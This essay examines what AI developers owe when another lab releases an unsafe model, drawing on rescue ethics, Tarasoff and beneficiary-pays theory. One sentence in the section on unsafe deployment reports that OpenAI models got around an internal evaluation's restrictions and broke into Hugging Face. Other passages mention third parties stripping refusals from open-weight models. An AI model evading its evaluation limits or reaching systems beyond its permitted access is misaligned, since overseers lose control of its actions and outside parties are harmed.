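# Responsibilities of AI developers for risks created by other labs' unsafe deployments

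## How one AI developer can gain from another's unsafe release

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, build the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They are known interchangeably as developers or labs. Each developer largely decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release. If it releases an unsafe model, the public bears most of the risk, while other companies can profit. A competitor can gain worried customers, a cloud company that hosts the model can collect a share of the sales, and an investor's shares in the developer can rise in value.

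Do those companies owe the people at risk more than a bystander would? A bystander here is someone who could do something about a danger but did not cause it, help cause it, or gain from it. Moral philosophers and courts have long argued about people who profit from wrongs they did not commit. Their answers depend on what the wrongdoer did, how the person who profited is connected to the wrongdoer, and what that person gained.

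### What makes a deployment unsafe

Deploying a model means putting it into use, either with the public or inside the company that built it. A deployment is unsafe when the developer leaves out the safeguards that the model's foreseeable dangers call for, such as tests before release, filters that block help with growing a pathogen, or checks on who is using the model and for what. This definition does not depend on whether harm results. A drug company that skips its trials has acted unsafely even if the pill turns out to be harmless. If a company runs every trial it should and the pill still has a rare side effect that no trial could have caught, the release was not unsafe, because the company could not have known about the danger.

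Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, proposed a two-part test in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The risk of harm must be one most people would tolerate, given how severe the harm would be, and the evidence behind that estimate must also be acceptable. For irreversible catastrophes, the risk must be very low. A developer that never tested its model fails the second part even if the model is safe, because nobody could have known that it was.

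The definition should include use inside the company because a model can do damage even if it has no customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

Whether a release is unsafe is often a matter of judgement. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its 2026 stock-market filing that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. Two careful developers could disagree about the same test results. It is easier to argue that a developer is responsible when it skipped a test or left out a safeguard it knew it needed.

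### Rivals and partners

A rival is a developer that competes with the releasing company for customers, staff or standing. A pure rival has no contract or ownership tie with that company, and a partner is a firm that has such a tie. Investors hold shares, or loans that convert into shares. Cloud hosts run the model in their data centres and often sell access to it, and app stores put it on people's phones. Chip makers and data centre owners supply the computing power. A testing contractor may examine models for several competing developers at once, earning fees from them and learning about them.

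Users of open weights are less closely tied to the developer. Open weights are a model's numerical parameters, which the developer publishes for anyone to download. A company, even a rival lab, can use them to run the model on its own machines, adapt it to a special task and avoid subscription fees. Third parties can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and Tom's Hardware reported that many models altered in this way are available on Hugging Face. Users may have accepted a licence but often pay the developer nothing, and a developer that regrets publishing the weights cannot recall the copies.

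The biggest partnerships involve billions of dollars. Microsoft (2026) described itself as OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder in its statement of the terms the two companies amended in April 2026. It said it has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap. Microsoft received $10 billion from its commercial deals with OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The article relays reporting by TechCrunch, which puts the revenue share at 20%, a figure neither company has publicly confirmed. Microsoft did not split the $10 billion between revenue share and payments for cloud services, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it depends on OpenAI's sales. Microsoft's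 stake in OpenAI was 24%, down from about 27% a year earlier.

Amazon and Google are in a similar position with Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. After the listing, Amazon holds 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the offer price of $83 a share, those stakes were worth about $159 billion and $147 billion, based on figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The shares carry no votes, and Amazon has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

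Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic and also sell access to its model, Claude. Their customers can buy Claude through existing cloud accounts; the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its checks on customers' identities vary by sales channel, NDTV Profit reported, so a cloud company can affect safety as well as sales.

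A developer's competitors can also be its business partners. All three cloud companies build models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic's filing describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceXAI, whose chatbot Grok competes with Claude and reaches many of its own users through other firms' app stores. Microsoft joined chip makers such as Nvidia and TSMC in a $26 billion private purchase of Anthropic shares alongside the listing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Microsoft therefore owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a customer who switches between them may remain a Microsoft customer. Any analysis of a firm's gain therefore has to identify whether the firm received it as a competitor, investor, supplier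 or distributor.

### How the gains arise

A benefit is any improvement in a firm's position caused by another firm's unsafe release, including money, saved costs, useful knowledge or a better reputation.

In the textbook case, a developer gains by winning customers from a less safe rival. Buyers who can see that a product is unsafe, and who care, refuse it or pay less for it, and a safer competitor gets the business. Askell and colleagues describe this mechanism but doubt that it works well for AI, because most buyers cannot assess a model's safety and may learn of a failure only after it happens. A developer that skips safeguards may also release sooner, with a model that refuses fewer requests, and so take customers from careful rivals before any of them return.

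A partner with a revenue share gains from every sale, including those that a missing safeguard made possible, and need do nothing more after signing the contract. Equity gains are less direct. Investors pay more for the developer's shares because they expect the new model to sell, and existing shareholders then have to mark up their stakes in their accounts even if they sell nothing. Amazon booked a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic this way in a single quarter of 2025, when a funding round nearly tripled Anthropic's valuation, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Asianet Newsable estimates that, since the listing, each dollar added to Anthropic's share price has been worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon. None of these reports links any of the money to an unsafe release, but they show how large a shareholder's gains from one could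 be. A serious accident could also reverse those paper gains.

Knowledge is a less obvious benefit. In discussing whether being first is worth much, Askell and colleagues note that a company that enters a market late can free-ride on the front-runner's research and knows more about what customers want and what regulators will do. Similarly, when a developer publishes an account of how its safeguard failed, competitors can fix the same weakness without having had the accident themselves.

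Another lab's unsafe release can also improve a developer's reputation by comparison. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its attention to safety, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press article on Boston 25 News. Another lab's lapse makes that pitch easier. A developer can also gain from new regulation. If a dangerous open-weight release led to rules that kept such models off the market, developers of closed models would gain customers. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that American companies calling for a slower pace have "some safety concerns" but also "some commercial anxiety" about cheap Chinese open-weight models. In the same article, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thinks many of the safety worries are sincere, warned against letting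 the companies form a "safety cartel". A competitor's claim that another developer's release was unsafe may be true, but the commercial motive is a reason to check it.

An unsafe release can also give other developers an excuse to spend less on safety. Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which one company speeds up by cutting its safety spending, which worsens its competitors' prospects, so they cut theirs to keep up. The competitors save money and can cite the first company's conduct as justification. Some developers' written safety policies leave room for this kind of adjustment.

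An accident may cost the whole industry more than rivals gain in these ways. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident at any leading lab could damage the reputation of all of them and lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm. Companies write the risk sections of investor filings to cover every contingency, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely this is. The reasoning is still sound, because customers who cannot easily tell one lab's safety from another's may come to distrust them all. A rival therefore gains most commercially from a lapse serious enough to make customers switch labs but not so serious that it puts them off AI.

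### Four invented companies

In a hypothetical example, a developer called Alder releases a model without safeguards against biological misuse. The model earns $500 million and creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100 billion in harm. Three other companies gain from the release.

| Company | Connection with Alder | How it gains | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | Rival | Takes in customers who leave Alder | $60 million |
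| Cedar | Partner (cloud host) | Hosts the model, knowing that Alder skipped tests, and keeps 20% of the revenue | $100 million |
| Dogwood | Rival | Cites Alder's release and drops its own safeguard | $40 million saved |

Cedar's $100 million comes out of Alder's $500 million, so Alder keeps $400 million. The expected harm, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is $100 million. The release is unsafe even though it looks like good business on those figures and would cause no harm 999 times out of 1,000. In the remaining case, the damage would be 200 times what the model earned, far more than Alder could be expected to pay. Askell and colleagues observe that a company may give such disasters too little weight when its losses are limited to what it can pay.

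Birch and Dogwood are both rivals with no tie to Alder, but they make their money differently. Birch only has to accept the customers who come to it, while Dogwood has to remove a safeguard from its own model, which adds a new danger to the one Alder created.

### Gains compared with what?

A company's gain depends on the baseline used for comparison. For the amounts in the table, the baseline is a world in which Alder releases nothing. In that world, Alder's customers stay where they are, Cedar has no such model to host, and Dogwood keeps its safeguard.

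A second possible baseline is the same model released with the safeguard. If that version would have earned $450 million, Cedar's 20% would have been $90 million, so only $10 million of the $100 million it received is due to the missing safeguard. Birch's and Dogwood's gains are the same under both baselines, because a safe release would have given customers no reason to leave and Dogwood no precedent to cite. The choice of baseline therefore matters most for Cedar, the partner, which would have made money from a safe release too. The safe version is the better baseline if Alder could have released it. If the safeguard was still a year from working, Alder's alternative was to wait, and the full $100 million is the fairer figure.

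Comparing a company's accounts before and after a release credits the release with everything that happened next, including changes that would have happened anyway. For example, Amazon's income from Anthropic's minimum spending commitments would show up as a gain after any new Claude model, although Anthropic owes that money regardless. Similarly, if OpenAI was going to reach the total cap on its payments to Microsoft before 2030 anyway, extra sales from one release would mean Microsoft received the money sooner, but the total would be the same.

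Companies that benefit from an unsafe release will prefer a different baseline, in which another developer releases an equally dangerous model in Alder's place. Cedar could say that it would have hosted that model and earned the same amount, so it gained nothing from Alder in particular. That may be true. But in a close race every company can say this about every release, which would imply that no company ever gains from an unsafe release, however much it earns from one.

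A developer's gain also depends on which effects are counted. Suppose Alder's model first took $80 million of business from Birch because it was released sooner, and $60 million came back once customers learned about the missing safeguard. Birch gained from the customers' return but is still $20 million worse off than if Alder had released nothing. Whether Birch counts as a beneficiary depends on why gaining from a wrong should matter morally.

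## What a developer owes when it has no tie to the release

Working out what a gain adds to a company's duties requires knowing what the company would owe without it. If Birch, the rival in the example, had won no customers from Alder, it would be a bystander, and philosophers and courts disagree about how much a bystander has to do.

### How much morality demands of a bystander

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning, and judged that he ought to wade in even though he would muddy his clothes. He explained this judgement with the principle that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He also offered a weaker version, that they ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so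 without giving up anything morally significant.

Under either version, the duty to help doesn't depend on distance or on how many other people could help. Singer rejected the argument that a person need only give £5 to famine relief because £5 from everyone would be enough. Not everyone will give £5, he replied, so giving more will prevent more suffering. He accepted that, with the world as it is, the strong version would require people to work full time to relieve suffering. He took this as a criticism of ordinary standards, not of his argument.

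David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, thinks the pond case supports a much narrower duty. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, he agrees that the duty is strict. The child has a right to be rescued, and a third person may use reasonable force to make a reluctant swimmer go in. But he holds that the duty normally falls only on someone physically close to the victim, because the victim usually depends on that person alone and the two have met face to face. This limit also keeps the duty rare, so that it does not take over anyone's life. Miller allows that someone at a distance may owe a rescue too, such as the operator of the only drone in an area who spots someone in peril through its camera.

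When several people could help, Miller says the duty belongs to the group, whose members must divide it fairly. So if four of five rescuers walk away from five victims, the fifth wrongs nobody by saving only one. He may still have a humanitarian duty to save more, but no one can force him to. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, argues that the fifth rescuer must do at least some of what the others left undone, and that the four who left have wronged him as well as the victims. On either view, Birch has some reason to act even if every other lab does nothing.

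Both philosophers leave aside how likely the harm is. The child in the pond will certainly die without help, while Alder's release will probably hurt no one. A 1 in 1,000 chance of $100 billion in harm still justifies some expense, but far less than a certain loss of that size would.

### The common-law rule and its exceptions

The common law, the judge-made law of most English-speaking countries, imposes no general duty to rescue. A driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian is liable, but a passer-by who leaves the pedestrian in the road is not. In a standard illustration, someone who sees a blind man about to step in front of a car has no legal duty even to call out. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d.) (Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm) § 37*, part of an influential summary of American law, states this rule under the title "No Duty of Care with Respect to Risks Not Created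 by Actor".

Courts make exceptions for people in special relationships, such as a school and its pupils or an employer and its staff. They also expect someone who created a danger to help the people in it, even if he was not careless. Finally, a person who takes on the task of helping must do it with reasonable care, since others may not step in if they think the victim is already being helped. Birch has no special relationship with the public. It would fall under the last exception only if it had promised to help, for example by agreeing to test other labs' models and report what it found.

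The leading case on warning people about a danger posed by someone else began in 1969. According to a complaint by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the therapist could readily identify as Tatiana. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tatiana or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

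In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California ruled that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists of Prosenjit Poddar, the patient who killed her, for failing to warn. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they conclude that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should conclude this by the standards of their profession. The therapists had no relationship with Tatiana, but their relationship with Poddar was enough to create the duty. Professional bodies objected that therapists predict violence badly and that patients need confidentiality. The court answered that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings, and that therapists should reveal no more than they had to. Justice Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence.

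The police also knew about Poddar, but the court held that they had no duty to warn anyone, because they had no special relationship with either him or Tatiana. A rival lab that learns about another lab's dangerous model resembles the police more than the therapists.

Plaintiffs are now trying to extend the therapist's duty to warn to AI developers. In February 2026, an 18-year-old opened fire at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police, although some of its safety staff urged it to. OpenAI told the federal court hearing the victims' lawsuits that it should not have the same duty to warn as a psychotherapist, according to Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist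 In Canadian Shooting Suits* (November 2026).

Another complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), is closer to the facts of Tarasoff. It alleges that a user's chat logs contained the names of the people he was stalking, and that OpenAI staff reviewed his account and restored it without warning any of those people.

These suits concern a developer's own users. If OpenAI wins on this point, a claim against a competitor that never dealt with the user would be even weaker. If OpenAI loses, it will most likely be because of its relationship with the user, which a competitor does not have.

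Many civil-law countries, where the law rests mainly on written codes, punish people who fail to help someone in danger. In France the penalty can reach five years in prison. In 2016 several customers at a bank in Essen, Germany, stepped over a collapsed man who later died. They received fines of several thousand euros, while the customer who phoned the emergency services faced no charge. These laws generally require only reasonable help that does not put the helper in serious danger.

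Most such offences involve a person in immediate peril, so they don't fit a risky software release well. Danish law comes closer, because it obliges people to alert the authorities, or take similar steps, to prevent impending disasters that could cost lives. But a prosecutor would still have to show that a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster counts as an impending disaster.

### Capacity to help

A rival lab can do things that an ordinary passer-by cannot. Miller's earlier article, *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), is about how to decide who has a special obligation to fix a bad situation. Brooks, a Durham University professor who has written on the theory, quotes Miller's reason for wanting an answer: it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it. One possible rule is to assign the job to whoever is most able to do it.

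Miller objected that this rule confuses effectiveness with cost. The strongest swimmer on a beach may also be the most frightened, so it may be fairer to send someone slightly weaker. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a blog post about the article, replies that fear reduces a swimmer's capacity only if it makes the rescue less likely to succeed. It allows that cost may matter in some other way, so a fair assignment can still consider both capacity and cost.

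Birch could be very effective at finding what is wrong with Alder's model, because its staff know what to test for, but it cannot add the missing safeguard or take the model down. Its capacity therefore supports a duty to investigate and report, but not a duty to make Alder's model safe.

Even that duty could grow without limit, because labs keep releasing models and a firm with good testers would have to examine all of them. A firm with a better safety team would owe more, which gives it a reason to keep the team small. Miller's idea of fair shares answers much of this. All the capable labs share the duty, and each owes only its part. Where people often need rescuing, he adds, society should assign the work to paid professionals such as lifeguards. Birch would therefore owe money or staff to a common testing body, rather than having to inspect the whole industry by itself.

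Until such a body exists, nobody has settled what Birch's share is. Finley's account gives a rough guide, in which each rescuer's duty depends on her abilities, the scale of the need, the total burden she can reasonably be made to bear, and how much others can be expected to do. The limit on the total burden matters most here because it stops the duty from growing with every new release.

### Special knowledge of the danger

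Suppose Birch's testers find that Alder's model gives real help with growing a pathogen. If nobody else has noticed, only Birch can warn the people at risk. Like the person the drone operator sees, they are far away but have only one possible rescuer, so even Miller's narrow duty might apply to Birch. The common law would still not compel Birch to speak, just as it did not compel the campus police.

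Birch can discharge this duty by telling someone who is able to act, because its knowledge is then no longer special. Labs may learn about many weaknesses in each other's models, but the duty requires only one report for each serious finding.

Wilful ignorance is a harder case because, if knowledge creates duties, a lab can avoid them by never testing its competitors' models. Miller accepts a similar result for individuals. He calls someone who deliberately avoids places where they might have to rescue people "something of a moral louse", but says that such a person breaches no duty to those people. A lab that chose to run no such tests would likewise escape this duty, though it would still owe its share of any common testing.

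Birch could also be wrong. The Tarasoff court tolerated unnecessary warnings, but a therapist has nothing to gain from a false one. A lab might win customers by accusing a competitor, so Birch should have stronger evidence before it accuses Alder publicly than before it sends Alder a private message.

### Having contributed to the danger

Birch may have helped create the problem, for example by publishing the method that made Alder's model so capable in biology. In that case, the exception for people who create a danger seems relevant.

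But nearly every lab relies on research that others have published. If every causal link counted as creating the danger, everyone whose work Alder used would have a duty to help, and the rule would rarely apply. Two of the factors the Tarasoff court listed for deciding whether a duty exists suggest a limit: how foreseeable the harm was and how closely the defendant's conduct was connected with it. A paper that shows how to strip out a model's refusals is closely connected with biological misuse, which the lab publishing it can easily foresee, while a paper on cheaper training is only remotely connected. A lab that published the paper on removing refusals should help to fix the resulting weakness, in proportion to its part in causing it.

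Birch may also have contributed through competition if its fast releases pushed Alder to skip its safeguards, as in the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues described. Birch could answer that other labs were pushing just as hard, so Alder would have hurried anyway. When people each claim to have made no difference, Finley answers with the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of voting, in which everyone who votes for the winner contributes to the victory even if no single vote decided it.

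That reply works only against firms that did something wrong, because Finley applies it to people who are to blame for not doing their part. A lab that sells a well-tested model also puts pressure on its competitors, and if this were enough to create a duty, every good product would create one. The argument is stronger if Birch had cut its own safeguards to release sooner, in which case Birch should restore them whatever Alder does.

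### What Birch owes without its $60 million

If Birch knows nothing in particular about Alder's model and did not contribute to the danger, it owes only its fair share of joint efforts such as testing.

If Birch's testers have found that Alder's release lacks a safeguard, Birch should tell Alder. Suppose a careful report would cost $200,000 in staff and legal time. The expected harm from the release is $100 million, so the report is worth its cost if it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of getting Alder to remove the danger. If Alder ignores the report, Birch should go to a public authority that can act. Whether silence would also make Birch complicit in Alder's wrong is a separate question. Miller thinks that a swimmer who steps in for an idle lifeguard can demand compensation from the lifeguard, and by the same reasoning Birch could ask Alder to cover its costs.

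Birch should do more if it published the technique that Alder's users rely on to misuse the model. It might lend engineers or share one of its own safeguards, even if this costs much more than $200,000.

Birch does not have to withdraw its own model, turn away customers who leave Alder, or compensate people whom Alder's model injures. Its duties would be much the same if Alder's release had cost Birch $60 million instead of earning it that much, except that a richer company can afford to do a little more. A claim by victims to the $60 million itself needs a different argument, such as the beneficiary pays principle, under which even someone who gains innocently from an injustice can owe a duty to its victims.

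## Whether benefiting from a wrong creates a duty to its victims

Suppose somebody has used Alder's model to spread a pathogen, however unlikely that is. The damage comes to $100 billion, and Alder can pay almost none of it. Birch still has the $60 million it earned from Alder's former customers, and Cedar has its $100 million share of Alder's revenue. Cedar knew that Alder had skipped tests, which may make it complicit. But if both companies are treated as innocent for now, does either owe the victims anything simply because it gained?

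Defenders of the beneficiary pays principle think people who innocently benefit from a wrong sometimes have a duty to its victims. They have applied the principle to affirmative action, colonialism and climate change, where the wrongdoers are often dead or unable to compensate the victims. Critics reply that receiving a benefit one did not ask for cannot create such a duty.

### Butt's argument from condemning the wrong

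The political theorist Daniel Butt argues in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that benefiting from a wrong can create a duty to its victims. In his example, which Knight summarises in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* (2013), four people each farm a quarter of a desert island, and each needs 200 kg of its only crop to survive the year. A works hard and has 700 kg. D tries to divert water from B and C but makes a mistake, and both C's water and D's own flow onto B's land. B's crop doubles to 400 kg, C and D have nothing, and D commits suicide. If the duty to save C falls on whoever is most able to help, it falls mainly on A. Butt finds this hard to accept, because B has the extra 200 kg only as a result of C losing her water.

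Butt's *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'* (2014) adds a case in which a woman hires a topiarist to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock, and leaves a note and £1,000. An enemy of hers swaps the note, so the topiarist cuts her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour, who is away on holiday, had meant to order the same peacock at the same price but forgot to post the letter. He is delighted when he returns, and answers a knock at the door with £1,000 in an envelope, expecting the topiarist. Instead he finds the woman, who explains what happened and asks for the envelope.

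Butt thinks the man should hand it over, though he reports that audiences split sharply over the case. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Someone has done wrong, the victim is worse off because of it, and the wrongdoer cannot put it right.
2. Anyone who condemns the wrong thinks it should not have happened, and so has a reason to want its effects reversed.
3. One of those effects is a gain that has gone to an innocent third party.
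4. The third party could pass the gain to the victim without ending up worse off than if the wrong had never happened.
5. Receiving the gain was not a choice, but keeping it is.

A beneficiary who condemns the wrong but keeps the gain is therefore inconsistent, and takes advantage of the wrong at the victim's expense. Butt imagines a bully throwing a child's ball over a householder's fence. The householder tells the child that the bully was wrong and that he wishes it had never happened, but refuses to give the ball back.

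The second step seems to apply to too many people. A stranger across the road can also condemn the note-swapping, and could reverse its effects by giving the woman £1,000. If condemnation commits people to repairing a wrong, it commits everyone who is able to help. Butt's fourth step excludes most of these people. The stranger would end up £1,000 poorer than if nobody had touched the note, whereas the man with the peacock would have exactly what he had planned to buy, at the price he had planned to pay. But someone who could help at no cost would be just as inconsistent as the beneficiary if they refused. So the argument singles out beneficiaries mainly because they can repair the wrong at no net cost, and their condemnation of it adds little.

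Butt takes his title from the philosopher David Hume, who objected to paying a contractor for house repairs he had never agreed to. If Hume had to pay, tradesmen could repair any house they liked and send the owner a bill. Butt agrees that the law should not allow this, but such a contractor chooses to risk not being paid, while the woman with the unruly hedge did not choose her loss.

Some people accept that the man would behave badly by keeping his £1,000 but won't say that he has an obligation to pay. Butt suspects that they are thinking of enforceable obligations. He offers them a weaker principle, under which a beneficiary can deserve blame for refusing to compensate the victim out of the gain, whether or not a court should make him pay. He worries about enforcement partly because an outsider can't tell how much a person values a peacock. A company's gain is easier to measure, since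 most of it appears in its accounts.

Butt also limits the principle to the "automatic effects" of a wrong. Every wrong changes what many people later buy and do, and he does not want each of them to owe something. The duty ends once the victim is no longer worse off.

### Giving up the gain but paying nothing beyond it

Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others* (2014), also think that innocent beneficiaries should give up their gains. In their main example, a 50-year-old man learns from his late father's papers that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. His life has gone much better as a result. The university's records show who was next on the waiting list. That person became a car mechanic, spent time in and out of jail, and was unhappy for most of his life.

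The man cannot return his education, so Goodin and Barry say he should pay the victim its cash value to him, including the higher income and contacts it brought, but no more. If he struggled at Harvard and gained little, he owes little, even if the victim's life was ruined. The wrongdoer should cover the rest, then anyone who was complicit. If none of them can pay, Goodin and Barry suggest spreading the cost across the public, as many countries already do for victims of violent crime. Neither the beneficiary nor the victim deserves the remaining loss, and once the beneficiary has handed over his gain, the victim has no better claim against him than against anyone else.

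So far, giving up the gain and compensating the victim have been the same payment. Goodin and Barry change the numbers to separate them. Suppose ten applicants got in through bribes, but only one honest applicant lost a place, because the school would have admitted nine fewer students without the bribes. If the only aim were compensation, the ten could split the cost of that applicant's losses and keep the rest of their gains. Goodin and Barry think all ten should give up everything they gained (disgorgement), and that the surplus could pay for measures against bribery in the admissions office. Otherwise, each person would owe less as more people shared in the gains from wrongdoing. Likewise, if a fire had destroyed the waiting list and the man knew only that his victim was one of 1,000 rejected applicants, he would still have to give up the money, even without knowing whom to pay.

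Beneficiaries are often unsure whether a gain came from a wrong. Suppose the father's letters only hint at a bribe. If the education was worth $100,000 and the son thinks there is a 30% chance that a bribe secured it, Goodin and Barry suggest that he give up $30,000. They accept that other rules are defensible, and note that someone who prefers to err on the side of justice would give up the full amount. They also expect beneficiaries to make reasonable efforts to find out where their gains came from, so the son can't avoid the duty by choosing not to read the letters.

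A person owes less if he has mixed the gain with earnings that are rightfully his, or has made plans around it that would now be very hard to undo. Goodin and Barry treat these circumstances as excuses, and leave open how often such excuses apply.

Goodin and Barry disagree with Butt about whether the wrongdoer's intention matters. Butt thinks the case for paying the neighbour is even clearer if the man's own mother swapped the note to please him. Goodin and Barry answer that a parent's guilty intention does not pass to the child along with the gift, so the son owes the same whether the briber wanted to help him or only to keep someone else out.

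### Incidental gains and the test of sustaining harm

No version of the principle can cover every gain that would not have existed without a wrong. Goodin and Barry describe someone who ducks into a bar to escape the smoke after an attacker flies a plane into a building. He meets a future business partner there and makes a fortune. He wouldn't have gone in without the attack, but they call his fortune an incidental gain because he received nothing that the attacker took from the victims. It's harder to say what separates an incidental gain from one the principle covers.

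Barry and David Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (2016), argue that benefiting from a wrong never by itself creates a duty to its victims. In their view, an innocent beneficiary has a remedial duty only if receiving and keeping the gain sustains wrongful harm, meaning that a claim of the victim's remains unresolved while the beneficiary keeps it. People have a strong duty not to contribute to wrongful harm, and Barry and Wiens count sustaining it as contributing.

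They develop the test through a series of cases. In Stolen Car, Bill steals John's car, gives it to an unsuspecting Susan, and disappears. Susan must return it because John has a claim to that particular car.

In Unwanted Car, Bill keeps John's stolen car and gives Susan his own old one. Susan has never had anything of John's, but Barry and Wiens think she still owes him. If Bill's assets were worth B before the theft and John's car is worth J, Bill has B + J after it, and John has a claim to J of that total. If John can't recover J from Bill, he can pursue whatever part of the total went to Susan, up to the value J. He couldn't do so if Bill had given Susan the car to repay a debt, because she would then have had a prior claim to its value.

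Terrorist Bombing is much like the case of the plane and the bar. To escape a bomb, Bill takes shelter in a café, where he meets Susan, and they start a very profitable business together. They have nothing that the victims have a claim to, so they owe the victims no more than other people of similar means do.

No Promotion is the hardest of the four cases. The senior members of a law firm run it in a way that holds women back from promotion. No particular woman can show that a particular senior post should have been hers, so no man holds anything that belongs to her. But the women have a claim that the firm not treat them this way, and the men who rose did so through an advantage that violated that claim. Barry and Wiens conclude that these men, including those who would have won promotion anyway, owe the women something, perhaps a willingness to go through a new, fair selection. A man who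 had the same advantage but got no material benefit from it has only the general duty to oppose discrimination.

So a beneficiary can sustain wrongful harm by holding something valuable that the victim has a claim to, or by keeping a benefit that an institution or social practice gave him in violation of the victim's claims on it. In either case, the duty ends once someone resolves the claim. If Bill sells John's car, gives Susan the money and later compensates John in full, Barry and Wiens think Susan owes John nothing. They suspect that she has no general duty to give up the money either, which is hard to reconcile with what Barry wrote with Goodin about the ten bribed students. If the state compensates John instead, Susan may owe the state.

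The test's results depend heavily on which claims people have. Suppose a thief takes Wanda's car, she misses a job interview, and Brent, the only other candidate, gets the job. His benefit looks as accidental as the meeting in the café, but Barry and Wiens suggest that everyone may have a claim that others not obstruct their part in a fair hiring process. If so, Brent should at least agree to a new round of interviews. Without that claim, he would owe Wanda nothing. The test is useful for organising disagreement about duties, but it can't settle that disagreement among people who differ over which claims exist.

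### Whether luck explains the duty better

Carl Knight agrees that B should feed C on Butt's island but thinks the reason is luck. B did nothing to earn a double crop, and C was not to blame for losing hers. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of risks they never chose to take. On this view, B already has a duty to help C, without a special principle about benefiting from wrongs.

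To separate the two explanations, Knight adds two people. The first is a bystander who is as well off as the beneficiary, but through natural talent. Under the beneficiary pays principle, only the beneficiary has a special duty. Knight objects that both were equally lucky, so they should share the cost. The second person is as badly off as the victim, but through natural misfortune. Suppose that she and the victim each live on $10,000 a year and that the beneficiary gains $10,000 a year from the wrong. The principle would raise the victim to $20,000 and leave the unlucky person on $10,000, while Knight would raise both to $15,000.

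Other critics also object to treating victims unequally. According to Duus-Otterström's *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (2017), Robert Huseby argues that the shared origin of a victim's loss and the beneficiary's gain is a "quite superficial reason" for favouring that victim. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also rejects the principle, and thinks luck egalitarianism can explain what seems right about it. Tom Parr accepts a narrower duty. He thinks it is bad when immoral plans succeed, so someone the wrongdoer meant to benefit has an extra reason to give up the gain. But Parr would weigh the needs of all victims of injustice, and of those who have suffered most, when deciding who should receive the gain.

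Barry and Wiens reply to Knight that luck can't explain why Susan owes the car to John rather than to anyone who has had bad luck. Nor can it explain why the partners who met in the café owe nothing, since they were very lucky too. Where the gain is only money, Knight could respond that the partners should pay towards helping the unlucky, and that a fund for all unlucky people is fairer than a debt to one of them.

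Duus-Otterström replies more modestly, asking only whether a beneficiary who is going to give up a gain has any extra reason to give it to the victims of the wrong that produced it. In his example, Ada steals $100 from Bob and gives it to Clare, and David loses $100 in an unrelated theft. If Ada set out both to hurt Bob and to please Clare, Clare can fully defeat the plan only by paying Bob. If she pays David, Bob is still $100 poorer, as Ada intended.

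Where there was no such plan, Duus-Otterström relies on what he calls weak restitution, the idea that resources should go to whoever would have had them without the wrong, even if that person never owned them. For example, Polly bribes a hiring committee to reject Adam, and Sam gets the job, which pays more than the one he would otherwise have taken. Adam never owned the extra pay, but he would have had it without the bribe, so Sam has a reason to give it to him rather than to some other cheated applicant.

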